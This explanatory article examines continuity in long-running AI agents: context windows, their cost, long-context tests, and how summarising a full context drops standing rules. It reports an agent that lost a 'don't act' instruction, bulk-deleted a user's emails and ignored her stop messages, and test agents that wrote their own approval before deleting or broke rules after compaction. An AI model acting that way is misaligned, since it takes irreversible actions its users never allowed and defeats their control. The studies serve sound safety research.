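# Memory and continuity in long-running AI systems beyond context length

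## What does continuity mean for an AI system that works for weeks or months?

An AI system that works for weeks or months has continuity if its later actions are based on the commitments, facts and permissions in force at the time, and if someone can trace the actions back to these. Continuity became a practical concern when companies began giving language models jobs that last for days. A language model is a program that takes in and produces text, and an agent is a language model set up to act towards a goal that a person has given it, for example by sending emails or running code. In the tenth week of a job, an agent has to act on what people told it in the first, except for anything that has since lapsed or been withdrawn.

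Continuity in this sense concerns records and obligations, as it does when one solicitor takes over a case from another. A system could keep its records in order and meet its obligations without anyone knowing whether it has experiences or stays the same individual from one day to the next.

### Calls, windows and sessions

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Training sets its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output), and ordinary use doesn't change them. Each call starts from the text sent with it. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes passing information to the model as the basic way of using it. A chat assistant appears to follow a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

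Engineers call that software the harness. In a typical round, the harness combines its instructions, the recent messages and perhaps some documents into a text and sends it to the model. The model returns a request, for instance to search a mailbox. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. If the text for a round in May leaves out an email from March, the model works as though that email didn't exist.

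Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, study the system as a whole and write it as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that assigns the job and grants the authority to do it. They use this notation because people credit the model with results that the whole system produces. Changing the harness can alter what an agent achieves while the weights stay the same.

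How much text fits into one call? Developers count in tokens, fragments that range from a single character to a whole word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. In late 2026 the leading developers offer about a million:

| Model | Context window |
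|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1,000,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 are input |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 tokens |

The figures come from the developers' pages: Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's model overview for Fable 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* again gives a figure of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's successor.

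A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which makes a million tokens about 2,500 pages. That would hold a great deal of office correspondence, but the window also has to hold the files the agent opens, the web pages it visits, the output of its tools and the text the model writes. An agent gets through these much faster than a person does. Price is another reason to send less than the maximum. At Google's list price, a full window of input to Neon costs $3 per call, or 15 cents if all of it is cached from an earlier call.

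So the harness clears the context from time to time, and a session is the continuous work between two of these resets. Compaction is a less drastic measure that replaces the older part of the context with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, but it risks losing something the agent will need. Google advertises Neon's reliable handling of compaction on the same page as its million-token window, which suggests that long sessions don't always fit in that window.

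Anything that must survive a reset has to be stored outside the context window. External memory is anything stored there that the harness can bring back into the window later, such as a file of notes, a database or a searchable archive of old messages. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term persistent state for everything that outlasts a session and can affect later actions, including permissions, login credentials and open tasks as well as memories.

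*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day campaign at Salesforce, a business software company, in which an agent worked to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward). One person checked in once a day. The agent's supervising session woke 211 times, and its context was reset 47 times. Some of these resets happened before the context window was full, because the harness deliberately starts a fresh session every few wakes. After a reset, the agent read a short file on the current state of the work, then its "standing decisions" (the answers its human supervisor had given so far), then the plan, the open unknowns and the notes on running experiments. It reproduced the result. Nijkamp and colleagues call this single campaign an existence proof, not a benchmark.

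In their account, long tasks are hard because they outlast four things: the context window, the life of a single process, the time between a person's check-ins, and the time until some component fails. A larger window extends only the first. A task can also be too broad for one context window. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. Agents working together at that scale need a shared record of decisions already made.

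### The office move

Suppose an agent is arranging an office move. On 3 March the head of operations tells it to send nothing to outside suppliers until she has approved the draft. That month, supplier A quotes £40,000, valid for 30 days, and the finance director caps spending on the move at £45,000. On 12 May, many sessions later, a colleague writes that the cap is now £60,000, and supplier A asks for £52,000. The agent has to work out whether it may place the order.

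Continuity is partly a matter of recall. The system has to find a seventy-day-old message, with the wording intact, among everything that has arrived since. Developers measure this ability, and Google Cloud reports more than 99% retrieval within Gemini's context window. But Ding and colleagues point out that a memory with perfect recall can still be unsafe, and the office move shows why. Even when the system finds every message, three things remain to be settled.

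**Does the commitment still bind?** A commitment is the system's obligation to someone to do something, or to refrain from it, until the obligation is fulfilled, released or ended. The message of 3 March created a standing instruction, which is a commitment that governs how the work is done for as long as it is in force. Has the head of operations approved a draft since? If she approved a letter of enquiry in March, did that end the restriction, or does an order in May need its own approval? She had a particular document in mind when she wrote "the draft", and an exact copy of her sentence may not reveal which.

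**Does the assumption still hold?** An assumption is something that a plan or decision depends on and that may stop being true. The plan assumed a price of £40,000, which was £5,000 under the cap. That price had a time limit, so the agent could have put the expiry date in a calendar. Other assumptions, such as the moving date or the amount of furniture, probably had no time limit. These can stop being true without anyone sending a message about it, in which case a search won't find the change.

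**Who may change the decision?** The £45,000 cap came from the finance director and the £60,000 cap from a colleague. Supplier A's new price is £7,000 above the first and £8,000 below the second, so whether it is within budget depends on which cap applies. The colleague may be passing on a decision the finance director has made, may have misheard one, or may be trying to get the move done. Supersession is the replacement of one record by a later one. Whether the colleague's May message supersedes the finance director's cap depends on authority, the standing to create, change or end a particular commitment or decision.

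One answer doesn't determine the others. The finance director may have raised the cap while the head of operations has approved nothing, in which case the order is within budget but still forbidden. Or the head of operations may have approved the order when the price was £40,000, and the cap may never have changed. An agent that checks one of these points and assumes the others can make a mistake even with every message in its context.

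### Competing definitions

People who write about continuity in AI agree that it differs from storage. They disagree on what else it requires.

For Tanguturi (2026), in *The Continuity Layer*, memory returns the past as someone filed it, while continuity returns the situation as it is now. He imagines a user whose sister has a job interview in May, gets an offer in June and starts work in August. Asked about her in September, a memory system lists the dated facts. A system with continuity reports that she is in the job and that the worry about the interview is over. Tanguturi lists seven properties that such a system must have:

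- its state survives the end of a session;
- it revises what is true now without erasing what was true before;
- it keeps track of the order of events, and of which are still active;
- it keeps separate stories separate;
- it can describe a whole situation instead of returning isolated facts;
- its state works with any model;
- the same design serves different fields, such as medicine and software.

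Tanguturi holds that a system with only six of the seven properties does not have continuity at all. That seems too strict. A system that handled medical records well but family conversation badly would fail on the last property, yet its patients' histories would be just as continuous. Tanguturi is at Kenotic Labs, which is building a product of this kind, and he derived the list from what broke during development, so some of it reads like a product specification.

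A system with these properties should notice when an assumption has lapsed, such as when a quote from March is no longer current. But none of the properties concerns who may change a decision or what the system owes to anyone. Tanguturi wants machines to reconstruct a situation so well that they can act without explicit instructions, like an insulin pump that works out its own dosing. In the office move, though, an explicit instruction is one of the things the agent most needs to carry forward.

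Nijkamp and colleagues set a different standard, continual operation without forgetting, and assign it to the harness rather than the model. They also give more attention to obligations. Their agent reads its standing decisions at every wake, takes orders from an authenticated principal (a person or organisation whose instructions the system is meant to follow) and must leave a listed class of decisions to that principal. It escalated 25 matters over the ten days. But "without forgetting" is incomplete as a definition, because an agent that remembered the £45,000 cap would still be wrong if the finance director had since raised it. Their harness does more than the definition requires, rewriting its state files in place so that they describe the present. The campaign involved only one principal, so it offers little evidence about what happens when two people with different powers give an agent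 conflicting figures.

Plushcap's *Continuity as a First-Class System Property in Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article that Jeremy Felps wrote for Hugging Face. Felps argues that engineers should build continuity as a property distinct from intelligence or scale, so that a system behaves coherently and stably over time. He says that without it, systems in long-term roles degrade unpredictably as they lose earlier decisions and constraints. He is right to include constraints among the losses. Stability is a more doubtful goal, because an agent should behave differently when its instructions change.

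Zhu and Cai prefer the term "temporal persistence", meaning whether objectives, memory, credentials and obligations survive across steps, interruptions and episodes. They insist that the text of a conversation, a memory of past events, a task record that an agent can resume, a learned skill and lasting authority are not interchangeable. This account fits the office move best, because there some of these can survive without the others. The agent may still have its login to the purchasing system after its permission to spend has ended. It may also keep "book supplier A" on its task list from session to session but lose the condition that the head of operations attached. One difficulty with their notation is that the single letter U stands, in the office move, for a company in which the head of operations, the finance director and a colleague have all written to the agent.

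## How much does a larger context window help?

With a larger context window, the harness can run for longer before it has to clear or summarise the context. In the office move, the agent could keep the exact wording of the head of operations' 3 March message for longer. A summary might shorten it to "get approval for supplier emails" and omit that she meant one particular draft. If all the old emails fit in the window, the harness also doesn't have to pick out the ones likely to matter for the next step.

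The research group Epoch AI expects longer contexts to help a lot, for two reasons. First, a model can't learn on the job by changing its weights, but it can learn from the text in its context. If that text covered months of work, including mistakes and their corrections, the model might get better at the job without further training. Second, longer contexts leave room for longer attempts in reinforcement learning, which matters for tasks like choosing a research direction, where it takes months to tell whether an attempt was any good. Training on long attempts may also help models stay coherent over long contexts. But it would slow research down, because if an attempt takes weeks to run, developers also need weeks to find out whether a new training method works.

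Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, at a time when Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window. The leading developers haven't kept up that pace, and their windows are still about a million tokens. Some smaller companies have larger ones. IT-Online's *SA's Refiant debuts long-context AI models* (2026) reports a 10-million-token window for Protea, from the South African start-up Refiant, and Mirendil (2026), which builds tools for AI research, reports the same size for its coding model Fern.

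### Long-context tests

A model also has to be able to find information in its window. nrehiew's *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* traces tests of this ability back to Needle in a Haystack, in which a tester hides one passage in a long text and asks a question that only this passage answers. A later test, RULER, hides several passages, some of them misleading.

Models soon did well on the simplest version, but other tests exposed weaknesses. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models used the beginning and end of a long text well but the middle less well. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

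Since then, the best models have closed most of this gap. Developers often report scores on MRCR v2, a test in which a user asks for several near-identical pieces of writing during a long conversation. In the eight-needle version, the model might have to reproduce the sixth of eight poems about the same animal. All eight match the topic, so the model must also keep track of their order. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives March scores for this version, and SoylentNews, reposting an article from The New Stack, gives some from May. OpenAI published its newer scores in September.

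| Model | Reported in 2026 | MRCR v2 score | Input length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 76% | 1M tokens | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 36.6% | 512K–1M | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March | 24.5% | 1M | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 74.0% | not given | SoylentNews |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 32.2% | not given | SoylentNews |
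| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 73.8% | 512K–1M | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 96.3% | 512K–1M | OpenAI |

OpenAI's best score in the upper half of the window rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months. Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. But Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6, though the testers may have used different settings.

Google reports a result for Gemini 4 Neon on a different test, GraphWalks, which fills the context with a long list of links between points and asks the model which points it can reach from a given start. The answer depends on many separate lines, so the test requires reasoning as well as retrieval. According to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, Neon scored 95.2% on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. *Lost in the Middle* and *Context Rot* are therefore poor guides to how well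 the best models of late 2026 answer a question about a long text.

### The cost of length

Most language models use a mechanism called attention to connect one part of a text with another. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, then draws most heavily on the values of those that match best. A text of *n* tokens therefore needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, or 500 billion for a million tokens and 50 trillion for 10 million, and the model repeats them in many of its components. Doubling the input quadruples the work, as SoylentNews points out. The model must process all of the input before it writes anything, which can take more than two minutes at the maximum length, according to AI Central's *The million token models*.

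The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token it writes. This store takes up expensive memory and grows in direct proportion to the text. The AI company Magic calculated in *100M Token Context Windows* that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, would need 638 Nvidia H100 chips just to store the keys and values for one user's context of 100 million tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each token takes up about half a megabyte. At that rate, a million tokens need between six and seven chips, and 10 million need 64.

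Engineers can reduce both the memory and the computation a long window needs. Magic reported that its own design needed a small fraction of one H100 for the same 100 million tokens. Sparse attention reduces computation by letting each token draw on only a small selection of the earlier ones. In DeepSeek's version, an indexer makes the selection by scoring every query against every key, so the computation for that step still grows with the square of the length. The start-up Subquadratic says its selection method avoids this. It offers a window of 12 million tokens and reports a speed 52 times that of ordinary attention at a million tokens. Cost can still prevent the release of a long window that is technically possible. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind decided against releasing a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for this reason.

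Agents raise these costs because they call the model often. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 for input cached from an earlier call. For an agent making 200 calls a day with a nearly full window, input would cost about $1,600 a day at full price, or about $40 if all of it came from the cache. The actual bill would fall between the two because each call adds some new text.

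An agent that reads and writes 2 million tokens a day would fill a window of a million tokens in half a day and one of 10 million in five days. The five-day figure fits Mirendil's description of Fern's window as enough for "days of an agent's work". The office move takes 70 days from the first message to the supplier's new price, so its full record would come to 140 million tokens at the same pace. Holding that record in memory would take about 890 H100s at Llama 3.1 405B's rate, and reading it would take 19,600 times as many comparisons as reading a million tokens.

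How long a context window lasts depends on how many tokens an agent uses each day. Epoch AI estimates that a person's reading and thinking at work come to about 100,000 tokens a day as text, so a million-token window would hold ten days of work. If the agent instead views its work as two screenshots per second, the same window lasts about half an hour. A single answer can also fill the window. Eastern Eye's *Google is giving its newest AI model a million-token memory* reports that Gemini 4 Argon can write up to a million tokens in one output, up from an earlier limit of 64,000.

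Developers whose models have million-token context windows still plan for those windows filling up. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows, because repeated summaries can lose details such as why a fix failed. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens, yet access to a file of its own notes still improved its play in a card game, by three times as much as it did for Claude Opus 4.8. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) address the same problem in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* by giving the agent a searchable log of its whole history.

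### Finding facts and following rules

Text in a model's context may not affect what the model does. Epoch AI gives the example of Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Some went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full.

MRCR and the needle tests can't measure this well, because they come with a question. When a tester asks for the sixth poem about an animal, the request specifies what to look for, and attention is good at matching a request to a passage on the same subject. But an agent about to place an order in May might see only a web form with a button marked "Confirm". Nothing on the form refers to the head of operations or to a draft, so the model has to connect the form with her message of 3 March on its own.

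A model can find a fact once, when someone asks for it, but it has to follow a rule at every step where a breach is possible. If a model obeyed a rule at 99% of such steps, and each step were independent, it would get through 200 of them without a breach only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Some questions are also difficult because no single passage contains the answer, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. Lockwood gives the example "What assumptions am I making that I haven't explicitly stated?"

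In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether models keep following rules as a conversation grows. In each of the 4,416 trials, one of 12 models was asked to debug a web application. At the second turn (a turn is one message to the model and its response), the model read a policy file with eight rules. Three required every response to begin with the word "STATUS:", include the incident's reference number and end with an audit marker. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

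After the first few turns, the user only asked the model to carry on. Then, at a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a detailed account of the incident, and a program checked it against the rules. Gamage has results rule by rule for four of the models. These are the percentages of trials in which they obeyed some of the rules:

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
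|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3: include the reference number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5: end with the audit marker | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
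| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gamage's results show that some models stop following some prohibitions, and that this can happen very early. No trial went much beyond 35,000 tokens, or 3.5% of a million-token window. Mistral Large 3, for example, kept giving the required reference number in the same responses that broke the rule on bullet points. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but this is too broad as a general rule. Mistral still avoided headings in 87% of trials at turn 25 and "however" in all of them. Qwen often left out the audit marker, which was a requirement, and Gemma hardly broke any rule.

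Gamage thinks a prohibition fades because the policy file competes for attention with everything that comes after it, so its share shrinks as the conversation grows. Another possible explanation is that the model copies its earlier responses. Every response that contains the reference number gives it another example to copy, while a response without bullet points gives it nothing comparable, and one with bullet points is an example of breaking the rule. Gamage favours the first explanation but accepts that the experiment can't fully separate the two. Separating them would require repeating the late turns with a history in which the model had never broken a rule.

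Another part of the experiment suggests that the kind of text matters as well as the amount. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, most models broke more rules. For two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage also tried neutral descriptions of similar length. The content of the tool descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% of the extra failures in Gemini and all of them in Llama. This is a problem for working agents, because their context fills up with material related to their tasks.

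Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions before a model usually starts to break them, which means at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. All eight rules in the study concerned formatting, and a model may follow "never reveal a password" more reliably than a ban on bullet points. The study also tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so it doesn't show whether Astra or Fable 5.2 would do the same.

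### Reminders from a second agent

Regular repetition works for a short list of rules written in advance, but an agent on a long job also has to act on what it discovers along the way. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for cases where information that should shape the agent's next action no longer does, even if it is still in the context. An agent may note a requirement and later violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or see a command fail and then try nearly the same one again.

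Wu and colleagues at Meta paired the agent doing the task with a second agent that reminds it. This memory agent reads the task description and the last eight messages, then updates a bank of notes containing facts and requirements, a record of what the first agent has tried, and a private summary of progress. It then checks whether anything in the bank is relevant to the first agent's next action, and adds a short reminder to that agent's next call only if something is.

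With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, the reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 37.6% to 45.9%, or from 32 to 39 tasks out of 85. When Opus 4.6 did the tasks itself, the reminders raised its score from 37 to 39 tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, Sonnet rose from 55.0% to 61.8% and Opus from 66.2% to 68.7%.

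In one of the airline conversations, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. Sonnet paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without the memory agent. With the agent, Sonnet received a reminder to rely on the records. Many of the useful reminders came just before an action that would change something.

Wu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Sonnet for the τ²-Bench tasks. The complete system scored 61.2%. When Sonnet saw the whole bank of notes at every step, it scored 58.6%, so showing it everything helped less than giving it well-chosen reminders. The evidence for letting the memory agent stay silent is weaker, since an agent that had to speak at every step scored 61.5%. An agent with no bank, which could comment only on recent events, still scored 60.8%, though it made Sonnet worse on the airline tasks. Much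 of the average gain may therefore come from having a stronger model monitor Sonnet's work.

A reminder can be well timed but out of date. The memory agent's bank of facts is meant for things that stay true throughout the task, and the agent has to delete an entry when it stops being true. If it doesn't, then in the office move it might remind the first agent of the £45,000 cap just before the order, even though the finance director has already raised the cap.

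## What is lost when a full context is summarised?

An agent can generally continue its task after compaction, because developers design the summaries for that purpose. But a summary can cover the task and its progress and still leave out a rule about how to do the work, such as the head of operations' instruction about supplier emails.

### Compaction step by step

The harness counts the tokens in the context and starts compaction when they pass a threshold. *Compaction*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives a default threshold of 90% of the context window. An example in OpenAI's developer guide sets it at 200,000 tokens.

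The harness then sends the conversation to a model with a prompt to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints two of these prompts. One, from Anthropic, is a request for anything that would help the model continue the task, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned. That prompt doesn't mention rules. The other, called Pi, has a heading for constraints and preferences. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses the Pi prompt.

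The harness then replaces the older messages with the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that recent messages can stay word for word, and that developers can write their own prompt if the default summary drops something they need. OpenAI's version makes it harder to find out what was dropped, because it returns the compacted material as an encrypted item that people can't read.

On the next call, the model continues from the summary and whatever else the harness kept. When the context fills up again, the harness summarises the summary along with the newer messages. A rule left out of one summary will therefore be missing from later ones, unless someone repeats it or the system has stored it elsewhere.

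In the tests by Wang and colleagues, these summaries reduced 100,000 tokens of conversation to between about 350 and 860 tokens. The length of the conversation made little difference. In one set-up, the average summary was 672 tokens for a conversation of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000. A summary of a long conversation therefore has to cover far more material in almost the same space, which leaves less room for any single sentence from the first day.

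An agent may not notice that its context has been summarised. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026), a second program pauses the agent, has a model summarise its context, writes the summary back and lets the agent resume. After one such cycle, Waites asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. It said no, and explained the summary as a briefing the system had provided at the start of the conversation. It answered correctly once Waites added a line to its context giving the number of compactions so far. Without such a record, an agent has little reason to check whether the summary left out a rule.

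### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

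Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox without trouble. She explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She called this a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The mistake is easy to make because a test too short to trigger compaction can't show what compaction will remove.

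Yue proposed this explanation herself and wasn't certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her when she told it to stop after the deletions had begun. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in command for this, the single word "stop". Her original rule existed only in the chat, but after the incident the agent added it to a memory file that compaction doesn't touch.

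Wang and colleagues recreated the situation under controlled conditions. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had access to a mailbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to suggest deletions and added "don't act until I tell you to". From then on, scripted user messages told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's prompt.

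The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each one five times, using a different phrase for "keep going" each time, which gave them 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the script repeated the rule in its first message after compaction, that number fell to 13.

The summary contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25, and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing. This pattern supports Yue's explanation, but the 100 sessions share 20 summaries, so the deletion rates are less precise than they would be if each session had its own summary.

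The 13 sessions are harder to explain, since the agent had just received the rule again. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The summaries may have contributed. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Repeating the rule does not correct such a description.

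### From a lost rule to a broken one

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) more directly tested the link between losing a rule and breaking it. In each trial, an agent received a rule early in a conversation, did some unrelated work, and then got a request that it could carry out only by breaking the rule. For example, one rule prohibited emails to anyone outside the company, and the later request was to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checked the agent's action, so the main result didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

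Chen ran nine such tasks three times each, with seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 trials. When the whole conversation was in the context, no model ever broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of trials. When Chen never gave them a rule at all, they took the prohibited action 47% of the time. These are the results by model, each based on 27 trials per condition:

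| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's model took the prohibited action more often after compaction (16 cases) than when it had never seen the rule (10 cases), though the difference could be due to chance. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal but leaves out the reason to refuse it.

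Chen then found that, in trials with five of the models, agents broke the rule in 0% of cases where the summary kept it and 38% where the summary left it out. These figures include trials in which hostile content had entered the agent's context, which can also cause a summary to leave out a rule. In 81 trials with ordinary compaction, the figures were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

An experiment with GLM-5.1 strengthens the case because Chen changed only the summary. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, but never when Chen put it back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, so a conversation of that modest length did not cause the violations by itself.

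This raises a question about GLM-5.1's perfect score in the table. Does the model follow rules better than the others, or does it write better summaries? Chen had three models act on one another's summaries in the five tasks with company-specific rules. The percentages show how often the acting model broke the rule, in 15 trials per combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
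|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 broke the rule about half the time when it worked from either of the other models' summaries. All three models did well with GLM's summaries. The average rate of rule-breaking ranged from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser, and from 29% to 55% depending on the acting model, so the summariser matters more. The acting model still matters, though. Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

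The type of rule also made a large difference. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse such disclosures, so they often refuse even when the rule is no longer in the context. No model could learn the office move's £45,000 cap in training, so if the summary leaves it out, nothing else stops the agent from overspending.

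Chen's 30% also depends on how short the summaries had to be. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and the agents broke 7% of them. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the agents broke 28%. Repeated compaction raised violations from 0% to 78% over four rounds, and an agent that works for ten weeks would go through many more.

### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues measured how often a standing instruction survives a single compaction. They wrote 15 instructions, such as "When you give measurements, use metric, not imperial", and added each one to the first user message of 50 long conversations. The conversations were chats, work with tools, or online research. They then used a model to check whether each summary still contained the instruction. A person who hadn't seen the model's verdicts judged a sample of 50 summaries and reached the same verdict on all of them.

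On average, 17% of the instructions survived. The average hides a wide range, as the figures for the summaries written by language models show:

| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
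| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did best, even though it summarised conversations of 220,000 tokens while the others summarised conversations of 100,000. Pi's heading for constraints usually helped, but in the chats both models kept fewer instructions with it than with Anthropic's prompt.

The position of an instruction also mattered. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36% of instructions in the tool-use conversations survived when they came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Wang and colleagues think late instructions survive more often because they are closer to the request for a summary, which comes right after the conversation. Rules that people set at the start of a long job are therefore more likely to be lost than later ones.

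Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive summarisation. In one set-up, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating the instruction also helped, but the gains levelled off at around 30 repetitions.

Losing the instruction also changed what the agent did. In one test, a model with access to tools got a request that would lead it to break the instruction unless it knew about it. The model complied with the instruction 32% of the time after compaction, close to the 28% when it had never received the instruction. Compliance rose to 99.7% when the researchers added the instruction after the summary. It was 73% with the full conversation and no compaction, probably because instructions can also lose their effect over a long context, as Gamage found.

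### Steady scores and missing rules

Compaction loses so much that it might hurt agents' performance on long tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested this on three demanding benchmarks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In PaperBench an agent reproduces a research paper, in ProgramBench it rebuilds a program from scratch, and in PostTrainBench it trains a small language model. They started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

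Scores barely changed across compaction thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that compacted regularly. GPT-5.4 did about equally well with about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored lower on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, with 0.38 compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

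Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the design of the tests, in which the goal never changes and the agent saves its work in files. If a summary omits a detail of the code, the agent can reread the file.

A rule that appears only in the first message can be lost when the context is summarised. ProgramBench has three such rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Averaged over all its summaries, Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Part of this gap arises because the GPT models' contexts were summarised more times, and later summaries carry over earlier omissions.

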